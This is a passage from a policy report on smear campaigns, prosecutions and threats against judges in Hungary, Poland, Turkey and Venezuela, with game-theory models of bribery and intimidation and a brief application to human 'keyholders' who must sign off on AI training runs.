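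It is debatable whether registering for the app counted as political activity. Tisza built it partly so that supporters could vote in its primaries, so registering is closer to taking part in politics than reading a party's newsletter is. Matusik replies that nobody told judges to stay out of the opposition's 2021 primary, and that a person may register just to get information. Either way, judges can vote, so they are bound to have political preferences.

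Other people on the list fared worse. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán cabinet listed government employees who support the opposition* reported that the prime minister's cabinet office had collected the names of ministry staff who appeared in the data and let the ministers decide what to do about them. At least one lost their job, according to RTL's *Jóváhagyhatta a Tisza Világot letöltő minisztériumi dolgozó kirúgását a volt államtitkár* (2026). In September 2026, after the change of government, police questioned Tamás Pilz, a former state secretary at the justice ministry, on suspicion of misusing personal data by approving such dismissals. By November, police had investigated the leak for a year without identifying a suspect.

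Opposition politicians on both sides have also drawn up or planned such lists. In 2019 an opposition mayor announced that he would compile a list of politically biased judges, then dropped the idea after protests. Fidesz has continued the practice in opposition. In October 2026 the data protection authority found that the party had broken the law with a web page listing employees of the new office that recovers misused public money (Oláh, 2026, *Elítélte a Fidesz lépését az adatvédelmi hatóság*). Fidesz had named the page after the communist-era secret police.

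### The Polish harassment affair

The judges' names in Hungary came from stolen data, but in Poland people tied to the justice ministry supplied personal information about judges. In August 2019 the news site Onet published messages between Łukasz Piebiak, a deputy justice minister, and a woman it called Emilia, who harassed judges online and by anonymous letter. She was married to Tomasz Szmydt, a judge who worked for the remade National Council of the Judiciary.

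One of her targets was Krystian Markiewicz, then president of the judges' association Iustitia. She planned to circulate a letter with rumours about his private life, and Piebiak encouraged her. When she said she hoped she would not go to prison for it, he replied that people do not get locked up for doing good. Onet also reported on a private chat group called "Kasta" (caste), an insult that Law and Justice politicians used for judges. Its members, several of them judges close to the ministry, discussed how to discredit their colleagues.

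Piebiak resigned the day after the first article. He denied wrongdoing and said he would sue Onet. Some of the evidence calls for some caution because it comes from people who took part in the harassment and later fell out with the others. Szmydt, who also spoke publicly about the group, is a particularly problematic witness because he fled to Belarus in May 2024 and asked for asylum there. The messages are much harder to dismiss than his recollections. Proceedings over the affair were still under way in 2026.

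Unlike those behind the Hungarian campaigns, the people behind this affair meant to stay hidden. A justice ministry has personnel files and contacts in every court, so it can find out things about a judge that a journalist could not. If it passes this information to a private person, the judge sees only an anonymous letter and cannot tell whether it came from a crank or from the government. Markiewicz could not answer his accusers properly until Onet published the messages.

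### Can Atalay and the Turkish Constitutional Court

A private citizen complained to prosecutors in the Hungarian case, but in Turkey it was a court that did so, in November 2023. Can Atalay, a lawyer, was serving an 18-year sentence over the 2013 Gezi Park protests when voters elected him to parliament in May 2023. On 25 October, the Constitutional Court ruled that keeping him in prison violated his rights to hold elected office and to liberty.

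The Court of Cassation, which had upheld Atalay's sentence, refused to comply. On 8 November one of its criminal chambers filed a complaint against the nine Constitutional Court judges who had voted in his favour, accusing them of violating the constitution and exceeding their powers. Pro-government newspapers attacked the judges. President Erdoğan said that the Constitutional Court had made many mistakes one after another, and his ally Devlet Bahçeli wanted the court closed or restructured.

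The two courts had a reasonable disagreement about the law. The constitution withholds parliamentary immunity from members accused of certain crimes against the state before their election. The Court of Cassation held that Atalay's conviction fell under that exception, but the Constitutional Court thought the exception too vague to use against him. Judges can differ on that question, but the constitution makes the Constitutional Court's decisions binding on other courts. Filing a criminal complaint over such a decision means treating the losing side's legal argument as proof that the winning side committed an offence.

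The complaint was unlikely to lead to a prosecution, because the Constitutional Court itself would have had to approve an investigation. But the same protection had not prevented the arrest of Alparslan Altan and Erdal Tercan in 2016, so the judges had good reason to take the threat seriously. They ruled for Atalay again in December. The Court of Cassation again refused to comply, and in January 2024 parliament stripped him of his seat. The nine judges do not seem to have been prosecuted.

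### Telling criticism from a smear

People should be free to criticize judges harshly, because a bad judgment can ruin someone's life and judges who never hear complaints will probably get worse. Amnesty and the Helsinki Committee asked the Hungarian authorities to accept criticism of rulings but condemn personal attacks. That request is sensible, but Magyar Nemzet claimed to respect the same distinction when it insisted in August 2022 that it had criticized Vasvári's professional work and not his person.

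A more usable test is to cross out everything in an article about the officeholder's character, motives, friends and private life, then check whether what remains explains why a decision or official act was wrong. If it does, the article contains real criticism, however rude the crossed-out parts are. If almost nothing is left, the article is a smear, even if every fact in it is true.

Tűzfalcsoport's August post passes the test where it reports that Vasvári exceeded the maximum sentence allowed under Hungarian law when combining a foreign sentence with others, and that the Kúria found his decision unlawful. The post also mentions that he once sued over 135 forints, well under one euro, which has no bearing on any ruling. Varga's complaint about authorization passes. The letter about Markiewicz fails, and any home address fails automatically. The 2025 list of judges also fails, because its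 publishers were not disputing anything those judges had decided.

The Dukán case is harder because, even without the words "blood judge," there is a serious complaint that Vasvári gave an injured student a long sentence on the word of the police. Magyar Nemzet was entitled to raise it, and to ask whether such a judge should lecture others on the rule of law. But the timing counts against the paper, which revived the sixteen-year-old case the day after an interview about something else. A single article would have been fair comment, but a week of articles ending in a call to remove him from the bench looks much more like an attempt to silence him.

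The critic's goal can also help distinguish criticism from a smear campaign. Someone who thinks a ruling is wrong usually wants a higher court to reverse it or parliament to change the law, whereas people running a smear campaign usually want the judge removed. This is only a rough guide, because some judges, such as those who take bribes, should be removed.

The regional sites' identical stories show that they shared a source, but not that anyone ordered an attack, because an ordinary news agency report may also appear in 20 papers under one headline. Evidence that someone directed the coverage has to come from elsewhere, such as the messages that Onet published.

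Courts can apply a similar standard, though slowly. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and others sued Mediaworks for publishing a list of people it associated with the financier George Soros. A court of first instance held that even public figures do not have to tolerate such personal attacks, and ordered Mediaworks to apologize and pay 14 million forints, about €34,000.

The test measures only fairness, not how much pressure the words create. Erdoğan's remark that the Constitutional Court had made mistakes passes easily, since it concerned the court's decisions and insulted nobody. But he made it as president, two days after a criminal complaint against nine of the court's judges, so it was probably more frightening than anything Bayer wrote about Vasvári.

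## How threats change the decisions of individuals and committees

A threat that works usually leaves little trace, because the official gives in and nobody has to carry it out. Counts of arrests and disciplinary cases therefore miss much of the pressure on officeholders. Economists have worked out fairly well how a threatened person can be expected to behave, but there is much less evidence on how real judges have behaved.

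### Threats without bribes

Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, model a politician who wants to be re-elected. The best policy depends on circumstances. Without harassment, the politician always chooses the best policy because voters reward it. When an interest group can harass the politician, the politician chooses it only in some circumstances, so even an honest and able politician may adopt a bad policy.

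The public can respond by making harassment more expensive and by giving officeholders "rents", meaning rewards beyond what they could earn elsewhere. Dal Bó and Di Tella add that it may be rational for voters to ignore press reports about a politician's private life, since a smear is not much of a threat if nobody acts on it. Most judges do not face re-election, but a judge who values her reputation among lawyers has a similar reason to decide well and is similarly vulnerable to smears.

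### Silver or lead

Colombian drug cartels used to ask new judges and officials "plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models that choice and includes smear campaigns and legal harassment among the threats.

The model has two stages. In the first, people decide whether to apply for a public post that pays a wage w. Each could earn a different amount privately, which stands for ability, and the recruiter picks the ablest applicant. In the second stage, a pressure group wants a favour worth π from the new official. It offers a bribe b for agreeing and threatens a punishment p for refusing. Agreeing also costs the official c, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. The official agrees if

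w + b − c ≥ w − p, which simplifies to b ≥ c − p.

Each unit of threat therefore saves the group a unit of bribe. Some officials will refuse whatever the offer, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them. If γ is the probability that the official can agree, the group chooses b and p to maximize

γ[π − B(b)] − (1 − γ)P(p),

where B and P are what the bribe and the punishment cost the group. The group pays for the punishment only when the official refuses, so a threat is cheap if most people give in.

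An example with invented numbers shows how much threats can lower the group's costs. Let c be 10, let nine officials in ten be able to agree, and let a bribe or punishment cost the group the square of its size. Without threats, the group must offer a bribe of 10, which costs it 100, so it approaches the official only if the favour is worth at least 100. With threats, its best mix is a punishment of 9 and a bribe of 1. It pays 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the official agrees and 81 in the tenth, where it carries out the punishment, for an average of 9. Because the group gets the favour in nine cases out of ten, a favour worth 10 is enough to cover that cost.

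If only half of officials could agree, the group's best mix would be a punishment of 5 and a bribe of 5, and the favour would have to be worth 50. Officials who refuse regardless therefore protect their colleagues by making the group carry out its threats more often, but they bear the punishment themselves.

The model depends on officials believing the threat, which is a big assumption because punishing someone who has already refused costs money and doesn't secure the favour. A group that will deal with many officials still has a reason to punish refusals, to protect its reputation. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 of them had resigned and two mayors had been killed. The mayors left office instead of changing a decision, but their resignations show how much fear a few killings can cause.

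### Who still wants the job

Threats also affect who applies. If the wage in the example is 50, an official who refuses ends up with 50 − 9 = 41, and one who agrees ends up with 50 + 1 − 10 = 41. Anyone who can earn more than 41 elsewhere stays away, whereas if there were only bribes, the job would attract people who could earn up to 50 elsewhere. Honest and corruptible officials end up equally well off, so in this model threats drive away able people whether or not they are honest.

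The damage from threats can reinforce itself. Weak officials enforce the law badly, which makes it easier to threaten officials, and those threats deter the next round of able candidates. Dal Bó and colleagues show that a country can get stuck in this cycle, though a temporary crackdown on threats might free it. They also find that officials with more to give away attract more pressure. AI keyholders could therefore face heavy pressure, because control of a large training run could be worth an enormous amount to a government.

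Higher pay is the obvious remedy, but it can expose politicians to violence. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and that criminal groups turned to violence against them instead. The improvement came from sitting politicians changing their behavior, not from better recruits. The findings therefore support the model's account of how groups swap bribes for threats, but give less support to its account of who applies.

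### What the model says about immunity

Immunity protects honest officials from false charges and corrupt ones from true charges. To compare the two effects, Dal Bó and colleagues give the courts a quality score θ between 0 and 1. Courts catch a share θ of officials who take bribes, and throw out the same share of false accusations. Immunity i also runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An official who takes the bribe can expect

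(w + b)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − m,

where m is the moral cost, and one who refuses can expect

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p.

Suppose θ is 0.1, so that a bribe-taker has a 10 percent risk of getting caught and 90 percent of false charges against honest officials stick. Complete immunity removes both risks, but it helps honest officials more. Corrupting officials therefore becomes more expensive, and fewer groups try. If θ is 0.9, the effects reverse and immunity mostly helps the corrupt.

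Immunity makes corruption harder when θ is below p/(w + m + p). If the wage w is 50, the moral cost m is 10 and the threat p is 60, the threshold is 50 percent. If the threat is only 9, the threshold falls to 13 percent, and immunity makes corruption easier even when the courts are rather poor. The case for immunity thus depends on the size of the threats as well as the quality of the courts.

Immunity may also help recruitment. In 2002 Mario Blejer, the new president of Argentina's central bank, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because the bank was struggling to attract distinguished professionals. Congress refused, and he resigned. In the model, more immunity attracts more able officials when courts are relatively good and a group is already applying pressure, but it also allows more corruption.

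One weakness of the model for this report is that θ measures two abilities at once, so it cannot represent a government that controls its courts and can have them convict critics and acquit friends. The model's pressure group is also private, whereas in Poland and Turkey the pressure came largely from the state.

### Moving a committee by paying for the deciding vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes sway a committee at no cost, even though this requires winning over several people instead of one official. The key condition is that the outsider can reward a deciding vote differently from other votes.

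Suppose that nine keyholders all oppose a training run, that five must sign to start it, and that each would suffer a loss of 10 if it went ahead. An outsider promises each of them 11 if her signature turns out to be decisive, and one cent if she signs and it is not. Each keyholder can then reason as follows:

- If exactly four others sign, her signature decides the matter. Signing brings 11 and costs 10, so she should sign.
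- If five or more others sign, the run goes ahead anyway. She may as well take the cent.
- If three or fewer sign, the run fails anyway, and she may again take the cent.

Each keyholder does better by signing in every case, so all nine sign. No single signature is decisive, because the other eight are enough. The outsider pays nine cents for a decision that costs the group 90. Each keyholder ignores the harm to the other eight.

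Threats can have the same effect. A government could threaten to ruin any keyholder whose refusal blocks the run, and to impose only a minor penalty on any other keyholder who refuses. If all the keyholders believe this, they all sign and the government punishes nobody.

The trick fails if all nine signatures are necessary, because each one is then decisive and the outsider has to pay every keyholder 11. It also costs more if keyholders dislike signing itself and not just the result. A judge who would be ashamed to sign a bad ruling will not do it for a cent, even if her colleagues have already decided the case.

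The offer depends on knowing how each member voted. If voting is secret, an outsider sees only the result and can pay members only for that result. To win five votes, it would have to promise five people 11 each if the run goes ahead, and then actually pay 55. Secrecy has to be strict, because members who can prove how they voted can sell the proof. A unanimous result also reveals every vote.

Secrecy gives less protection against threats. A government strong enough to ruin all nine keyholders if the run fails does not need to know who refused, and it still pays nothing if they give in. But it would have to be willing to punish people who had obeyed, and a brave keyholder could refuse without anyone knowing. The drawback is that nobody can identify a corrupt member either.

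Courts differ in whether they reveal how each judge voted. Panels of judges in much of continental Europe deliberate in secret, although dissenters can sometimes publish their opinions (van Dijk and Jonski, 2025, *Hungarian Judges' Attitudes Towards the Illiberal State*). In Turkey, the constitutional judges' votes in the Atalay case were known, so the Court of Cassation could aim its criminal complaint at the nine who had voted in his favour.

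### Nine keyholders under pressure

Even without offers of this kind, the safety of a committee depends on whether its members give in separately or together. Take nine keyholders again, with five signatures required, and suppose that none of them wants to approve a run. If each yields to pressure with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that at least five yield is

C(9,5)·0.3⁵·0.7⁴ + C(9,6)·0.3⁶·0.7³ + … + 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.10,

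where C(9,5) is the number of ways to choose five people from nine.

Now suppose that half the time something such as a colleague's arrest frightens all the keyholders, and each then yields with probability 0.6. The rest of the time nobody yields. Each keyholder still yields 30 percent of the time on average, but the chance that at least five yield is half of 73 percent, or about 37 percent. Interviewing the keyholders one by one would not reveal the difference.

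The designers might respond by requiring seven signatures. Blocking a run takes n − m + 1 refusals, so three people could then block one, compared with five before. The table shows a government's chance of forcing an approval that all nine oppose, or a refusal when all nine would have approved.

| What the government wants | How keyholders yield | 5 of 9 must sign | 7 of 9 must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
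| Approval | Independently | 10% | 0.4% |
| Approval | Common shock | 37% | 12% |
| Refusal | Independently | 10% | 54% |
| Refusal | Common shock | 37% | 49% |

A higher threshold cuts the risk from pressure to approve by a factor of about 23 when officials are pressured separately, but by a factor of three when a common shock affects them all. In both cases it makes obstruction easier. These figures rest on invented probabilities, and nobody has measured how often a frightened official yields.

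### Why the effect on rulings is hard to measure

Ideally, a researcher would compare how the same judges ruled in similar cases before and after a threat, and do the same for judges who faced no threat. The main difficulty is that governments often replace some judges while threatening others. If a court starts ruling for the government after half its members have been replaced, the remaining members may be ruling as they did before. Court presidents can also assign sensitive cases to judges who favor the government, and people who expect to lose may stop suing, which changes the mix of cases.

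Argentina offers some of the best evidence. In *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002), the political scientist Gretchen Helmke analysed more than 7,500 individual decisions by the country's Supreme Court justices between 1976 and 1995. The justices ruled against weak governments, both military and elected, significantly more often as those governments neared their end. Helmke argues that judges without secure tenure turn against a government that is losing power, to improve their standing with the next one.

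The replacement of judges probably doesn't explain that pattern, because the shift came before the new government could appoint anyone. It is harder to rule out that failing governments may do more things that deserve to lose in court. Helmke also found the increase within particular subsets of cases and after controlling for other factors. But the study measures how judges respond to changes in political power, not to a prosecution or a smear.

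There seems to be no causal estimate of how the purge in Turkey after 2016 changed the rulings of the judges who stayed. The closest work, a thesis by Sener, covers an earlier period. It compares votes on Turkey's Constitutional Court before and after the 2010 constitutional amendments changed the court's membership. Judges were significantly less likely to find a law unconstitutional in annulment cases between 2010 and 2016 than between 2002 and 2010. The change in membership is at least as good an explanation for this as fear, and the laws under challenge may also have differed.

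Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s rule of law index plummets to historic lows* reports that an index of judicial independence fell from 0.71 in 2016 to 0.19 in 2022. After the 1980 coup it had never dropped below 0.41. The index covers the whole country, so it does not separate the effect of any fear among the remaining judges from the effects of the dismissals, the new appointments and the 2017 constitutional changes.

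A better study could use difference-in-differences, as Bodrumlu (2024) did to study how the dismissal of nearly 130,000 Turkish public employees affected public services. This method compares changes over time in places that the dismissals hit harder with changes in places that they hit less. The study would compare courts in the same way, looking only at judges who kept their posts. It would need access to the rulings and a way to tell which judge wrote them.

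There is no well-known causal estimate of the chilling effect in Poland after 2018 either. Such an effect would show up among the thousands of judges nobody charged. The judges whom the Disciplinary Chamber suspended had already shown that they would not give in easily, so they are a poor group to study. One of them, Maciej Ferek, said that suspension had not changed how he would rule.

### Surveys of European judges

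Where rulings are hard to compare, researchers can ask judges directly. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) invites all judges in participating countries to answer an anonymous questionnaire, and 19,136 judges from 30 countries answered in early 2025. Six percent said they had come under inappropriate pressure to decide a case in a specific way during the previous three years, and fewer than 1 percent said this happened regularly (ENCJ 2025).

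About 5 percent said they had been affected by disciplinary or other official action, or the threat of it, because of how they had decided a case. The figure was 4 percent in 2022. By country, it ranged from close to zero in Denmark and the Netherlands to 12 percent in Moldova and 39 percent in Ukraine.

The 39 percent of Ukrainian judges who said a disciplinary threat or action had affected them did not necessarily change their rulings. The effect could have been sleepless nights or a month spent on paperwork. Only 12 percent of all Ukrainian respondents reported inappropriate pressure to decide a case in a specific way, so at least 27 percent had felt the effects of a disciplinary threat or action without reporting that kind of pressure. Perhaps many of them faced complaints from losing parties after the ruling.

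Some of the percentages are also based on very few people. Northern Ireland had the highest share reporting inappropriate pressure, at 14 percent. Only 37 judges there answered the question about physical attacks, which suggests that the 14 percent represents about five people.

Judges may more readily see a lack of independence in other judges than in themselves. On average they rated their own independence at 9.0 out of 10 and that of judges in their country at 8.4. Few reported pressure on themselves, but 19 percent believed that the media had inappropriately influenced the decisions of individual judges in their country. The share was 38 percent in Hungary, where pro-government papers had attacked judges by name, and 51 percent in Croatia, so a campaign like Hungary's is not the only possible cause.

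The survey has little data on the two countries with the harshest measures. Poland has not taken part in recent rounds because its judicial council is outside the network, and Turkey did not take part. A survey of sitting judges also leaves out those who were dismissed or resigned in fear. All these figures come from judges' own reports, not from a comparison of their rulings before and after a threat.

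### Hungarian judges and the limits of fear

Van Dijk and Jonski used the Hungarian responses to the 2022 survey to look for judges who might agree with Viktor Orbán's government. The questionnaire did not ask about politics, so they relied on whether each judge felt their independence was respected by the government and by the National Judicial Council, which often opposed the government. About 29 percent of Hungarian judges had responded, and the study used 778 of their responses.

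About 30 percent of the judges felt respected by the council but not by the government, and 8 percent felt respected by the government but not by the council. Another 35 percent felt respected by both, and 4 percent by neither. The rest were unsure about one or both. Van Dijk and Jonski call the 8 percent "illiberals within" and suggest that such judges can help a government take over the courts from inside.

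Rulings that favour the government may also come from judges who agree with it and do not need to be frightened. If court presidents send these judges the important cases, a small minority may be enough. In 2022, 19 percent of Hungarian respondents believed that someone had broken the rules for allocating cases to influence an outcome, according to Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. By 2025 the share was 30 percent. The increase is large, although the respondents were not all the same people and the question measured belief, not confirmed violations.

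The 35 percent who felt respected by everyone are harder to interpret. They may have been afraid to criticize the government even anonymously, or they may have mostly handled cases in which the government had no interest, such as divorces and unpaid bills. Van Dijk and Jonski admit they have no convincing explanation. They also cite earlier work describing Hungarian judges as hierarchical and deferential well before Orbán's changes, so recent pressure may not explain all of their caution.

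Interviews give a better sense of what the fear is like, though not of how common it is. Amnesty International Hungary's *Fearing the Unknown* (2021) quotes a judge who was asked what silent colleagues were afraid of. The judge replied, "I have no idea", and suspected that they did not know either. In Amnesty International's *Hungary*, another judge wondered whether anyone in the city of Pécs would grant asylum if they feared that the immigration authority would take the case to the Constitutional Court. This second example concerns a ruling, which is what matters most here, but the feared event was a legal challenge rather than a personal punishment.

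Hungarian judges later protested publicly, which counts against the idea that they had fallen silent. In late 2024 the government tied a pay rise to judges' acceptance of reforms that it had not yet defined. Amnesty International Hungary recounted in April 2026 that 441 judges, about 15 percent of the total, publicly condemned the deal in just over a week. The judicial council withdrew from the deal in January 2025. Judges demonstrated in February, and some held a candlelit protest after Orbán compared opponents, including judges, to bugs in a speech that March.

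Courts also ruled against the country's most senior judge, András Varga Zs., the president of the Kúria. He had suspended András Kovács, a judge who criticized how the court allocated cases, as head of a panel. In June 2025 a Budapest appeal court ruled that the suspension was unlawful, and another court ruled that the Kúria had unlawfully dismissed an adviser over a planned academic paper.

Speaking out about pay alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than ruling alone against the government, so the protests are weak evidence of how judges rule. The two judgments are stronger evidence, because identifiable judges ruled against someone with power over judicial careers, but two judgments can't show what happened in the other courtrooms.

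### María Lourdes Afiuni

People often cite Venezuela to show that punishing one judge can frighten a whole judiciary. On 10 December 2009 María Lourdes Afiuni, a judge in Caracas, granted bail to Eligio Cedeño, a banker accused of breaking currency controls. Police arrested her the same day without a warrant, according to EU SEE's *Closure of the Afiuni case* (2026). United Nations experts had already found Cedeño's detention arbitrary, but he promptly fled, which the government could cite against her. President Hugo Chávez publicly demanded that she get 30 years in prison.

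Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela* (2010) describes how the authorities held her in a women's prison with convicts, some of whom she had tried. Other inmates insulted and threatened her. A court later sentenced her to five years for "spiritual corruption", which is not an offence under Venezuelan criminal law. *Rule of law* (Verbruggen, 2021) reports that the country's supreme court upheld the sentence in November 2020. Her relatives learned on 7 August 2026 that the case had been closed, after more than 16 years.

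Lawyers and UN officials have spoken of an "Afiuni effect", meaning that other judges became too frightened to rule against the government. LatinNews' *Venezuela* (2026) says that Chávez's treatment of the courts cowed any remaining independent judges. Eleazar Saldivia, an exiled judge, called it "a moment of judicial terror" in JURIST's *What happened in Venezuela can happen anywhere* (2025). The Venezuelan government dismissed the idea as "mere speculations", according to ISHR's *María Lourdes Afiuni*.

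The government had every reason to say so, but nobody does seem to have measured the effect. The claims rest on testimony from judges and lawyers, without a comparison of rulings from before and after December 2009. That testimony deserves some weight, because a judge who watched a colleague go to prison over a bail order is well placed to describe the fear, but it can't be used to work out how many rulings changed.

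Venezuelan judges had other reasons to obey. Saldivia says an emergency commission fired about 60 percent of judges without hearings and replaced them according to their politics. The International Commission of Jurists' *Judges on the Tightrope* (2021) explains that most of the country's judges hold provisional posts and that the supreme court can remove them without a disciplinary procedure. The practice predates 2009. Caracas Chronicles' *Judicial purges* (2004) reports that two Caracas judges lost their posts after freeing opposition protesters, at a time when 85 percent of judges were provisional.

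A judge who can lose her job over one ruling may comply without thinking about prison. Afiuni's arrest may well have frightened judges who had been willing to risk dismissal, but it came after years in which judges were replaced and easily removed. A careful study would take judges who were on the bench both before and after her arrest, compare their bail orders in political cases across the two periods, and check whether the same judges also became stricter in ordinary cases.

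## Immunity from prosecution

Immunity legally protects an officeholder from arrest, prosecution or lawsuits, and is meant to prevent arrests like María Lourdes Afiuni's. Countries grant it in several forms, each of which leaves different gaps in that protection.

### What each kind of immunity protects

Functional immunity covers only acts done in the exercise of the office. Nobody can prosecute or sue a judge for wrongly acquitting a defendant, but police can charge her with drunk driving. Most versions also exclude deliberate crimes committed through the office, such as selling a verdict, because these are not part of the job.

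Many countries also bar prosecutors from arresting or charging a judge, even over a private matter, until a named body consents. Lawyers often call this inviolability. In Poland that body is a disciplinary court, which must decide whether there is a "sufficiently justified suspicion" of an offence, a test that the European Court of Human Rights' *Włodzimierz Wróbel against Poland* (2025) quotes. The disciplinary court has fourteen days to examine a request. Prosecutors can ask it to keep their documents from the judge, in which case it sits behind closed doors.

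International immunity comes from a treaty or from the founding rules of an international body, so an official's own government cannot lift it. Some officials get only functional immunity, while others get roughly what a diplomat has, which protects their person, home and papers. The organization decides whether to waive the immunity. The UN Secretary-General, for example, is supposed to waive an official's immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

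| | Functional immunity | Inviolability | International immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Official acts | Arrest and prosecution for almost any offence | Official acts, or also the person, home and papers |
| Who can lift it | Usually nobody, though a court decides whether an act was official | A court, a judicial council or parliament | The international organization |
| When it ends | Never, for past official acts | When the body consents, and in some countries when the official leaves office | Diplomatic protection ends with the post, but official acts stay protected |
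| What it leaves exposed | Taxes, property and the rest of private life | Inquiries before a charge, and often searches and leaks | Private acts if the immunity is only functional, and everything if the government ignores it |

These protections do little for relatives, who can lose their jobs or face tax audits, and they don't stop politicians from discussing an accusation on television.

### Beata Morawiec

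Beata Morawiec, a criminal judge in Kraków with over thirty years' experience, was in conflict with Poland's justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, well before prosecutors accused her of anything. He dismissed her as president of the regional court in November 2017, and his ministry published a press release blaming her for poor supervision. She sued for an apology and won at first instance in January 2019. She also led the judges' association Themis, which in August 2019 called on Ziobro to resign over the harassment affair.

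In September 2020 anti-corruption agents and a prosecutor arrived at Judge Morawiec's home at 6.30 in the morning with a search warrant, and she handed over her laptop and USB drives. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Morawiec v. Poland* (2026) quotes this account from a report by the judges' association Iustitia. On 14 September prosecutors asked the Disciplinary Chamber to lift her immunity. They alleged that she had accepted a mobile phone from a defendant in return for a favourable judgment, and had taken public money for a report she never wrote.

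Two days before the hearing, state television used excerpts from the prosecutors' files to suggest that she had used her position to commit crimes. A deputy justice minister said on the programme that she might be opposing the reforms to protect her own interests. She still had immunity then, but it had not prevented the search or the broadcast.

On 12 October one member of the Chamber, sitting alone, found a reasonable suspicion against her. He lifted her immunity, suspended her and cut her pay by half, the maximum. She had to accept financial help from others. She told the ECtHR that the stress of the public attacks had contributed to her depression.

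Her lawyers and a local deputy disciplinary commissioner appealed in her favour. On 7 June 2021 three other members of the Chamber restored her immunity. They found that the main witness had often changed his story and that prosecutors had gathered too little evidence. Morawiec returned to work after 238 days and received her withheld salary, though without interest. Ziobro complained that the ruling put judges above the rules that apply to ordinary citizens. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022.

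The government told the ECtHR that the case had nothing to do with her opinions. It came out of an investigation of corruption at the Kraków Court of Appeal, which began in 2016 and led to charges against almost sixty people. An investigation of that size probably wasn't started just to catch one critic, but prosecutors can add a critic to an existing investigation on weak evidence.

The ECtHR ruled for Morawiec in February 2026, more than five years after she applied, and awarded her €21,000. It noted that the prosecutors answered to Ziobro, whom she had criticized, and that the Chamber had found the allegations unsubstantiated. It concluded that the measures could be regarded as a disguised sanction for what she had said.

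The government also argued that she no longer had grounds to complain because she had won her appeal. The ECtHR disagreed because the judges who restored her immunity had been appointed through the same flawed procedure as the judge who had lifted it. Those judges had also expressly rejected her argument that the Chamber was not a lawful court. By contrast, the judges who ended Igor Tuleya's suspension had been appointed in a way that raised no such doubt, and they acknowledged the Chamber's defects.

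### Włodzimierz Wróbel

Włodzimierz Wróbel is a Supreme Court judge and a professor of criminal law. In January 2020 he helped draft the resolution in which the older Supreme Court judges said the Disciplinary Chamber was not an independent court. That May he received 50 of 95 votes when the judges nominated candidates for First President, but Poland's president appointed someone who had received 25.

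The case against Wróbel concerned a judgment of 16 October 2019, in which he and two colleagues overturned the conviction of a man known as P.F. and sent his case back to a lower court. According to prosecutors, Wróbel should have checked whether P.F. was in prison. P.F. was in prison, and he stayed there for another 33 days, until a guard alerted the Supreme Court's registry. A court later sentenced P.F. to eighteen months and counted those days towards the sentence.

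Prosecutors opened an investigation in December 2020, after the resolution and the vote. In March 2021 they asked the Chamber to let them charge Wróbel with unintentional negligence, which carries up to two years in prison. Holding P.F. in prison for a month without a conviction in force was a serious mistake, but P.F. would have had much the same complaint against a court clerk. Treating such a mistake as a crime would be unusual without some sign of intent.

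On 31 May the Chamber refused. It thought that Wróbel had been negligent but that ordinary disciplinary proceedings could have dealt with his negligence. Prosecutors appealed, and the Chamber scheduled a hearing for 9 February 2022. On 8 February the ECtHR issued an interim measure, a binding order that applies until a court has decided the case. The order told Poland that the Chamber must not rule on Wróbel's immunity. The Chamber cancelled the hearing the same day, citing "formal grounds."

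After the change of government, prosecutors withdrew their appeal, and in October 2024 they closed the investigation because they saw no crime. They withdrew the original request in February 2025. A month later the ECtHR rejected Wróbel's complaint as premature, since the immunity proceedings were still formally open, but he could apply again. He never lost his immunity, but the request to prosecute him had been pending for almost four years.

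### Józef Iwulski

Józef Iwulski headed the Supreme Court's labour chamber, which had sent more questions about Poland's judicial changes to the CJEU than any other part of the Court. The accusation against him concerned a case from 1982, when Poland was under martial law. He took part in convicting Leszek W., who had distributed leaflets showing the country surrounded by barbed wire. Leszek W. got three years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1992.

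The request came from prosecutors at the Institute of National Remembrance, a state body that investigates Nazi and communist crimes. They argued that handing out the leaflets was not an offence even under the law of the time, and that the sentence was meant to deter other activists. On 2 July 2021 the Disciplinary Chamber lifted Iwulski's immunity, suspended him and cut his pay by 25 percent, as Notes from Poland (2021) reported. Thirteen days later the CJEU ruled that Poland had failed to guarantee the Chamber's independence.

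Iwulski's lawyers said the real aim was to get hold of his chamber's case files and end the cases that had gone to the CJEU. Adam Strzembosz, a former president of the Supreme Court, testified that judges under communism had faced enormous pressure and that Iwulski had not been a servant of the regime. Both claims may be true, but neither fully addresses the complaint of a man who was imprisoned over a leaflet. The timing is still suspicious, because the conviction had been officially discredited for 29 years. Iwulski could appeal, and it is unclear whether prosecutors ever charged him. There does not seem to be an ECtHR judgment on his case.

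Counting Tuleya's case, the Disciplinary Chamber initially granted two of these four requests from prosecutors and refused two. Its appeal panels then reversed the first ruling on both Tuleya and Morawiec. The evidence differed from case to case, but members also disagreed about the same evidence, so a judge's immunity depended heavily on who sat on the panel, and a judge deciding whether to criticize the minister could hardly rely on having immunity.

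### Aydın Sefa Akay

International immunity should avoid this problem, because the government that wants to prosecute has no say in lifting it. Aydın Sefa Akay, a former Turkish diplomat, was a judge of the UN court that finishes the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its judges have diplomatic immunity while engaged in its business. They mostly work from home. From July 2016, Akay was on a panel considering whether to reopen the case of Augustin Ngirabatware, a former Rwandan minister convicted of inciting genocide.

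Turkish police detained Akay in September 2016, accusing him of belonging to Fethullah Gülen's movement. The UN told Turkey that he had immunity and asked for his release. In January 2017 Theodor Meron, the American judge who presided over the UN court, ordered Turkey to free him and stop the prosecution by 14 February. Turkey did neither, and Meron reported the refusal to the Security Council, which took no effective action.

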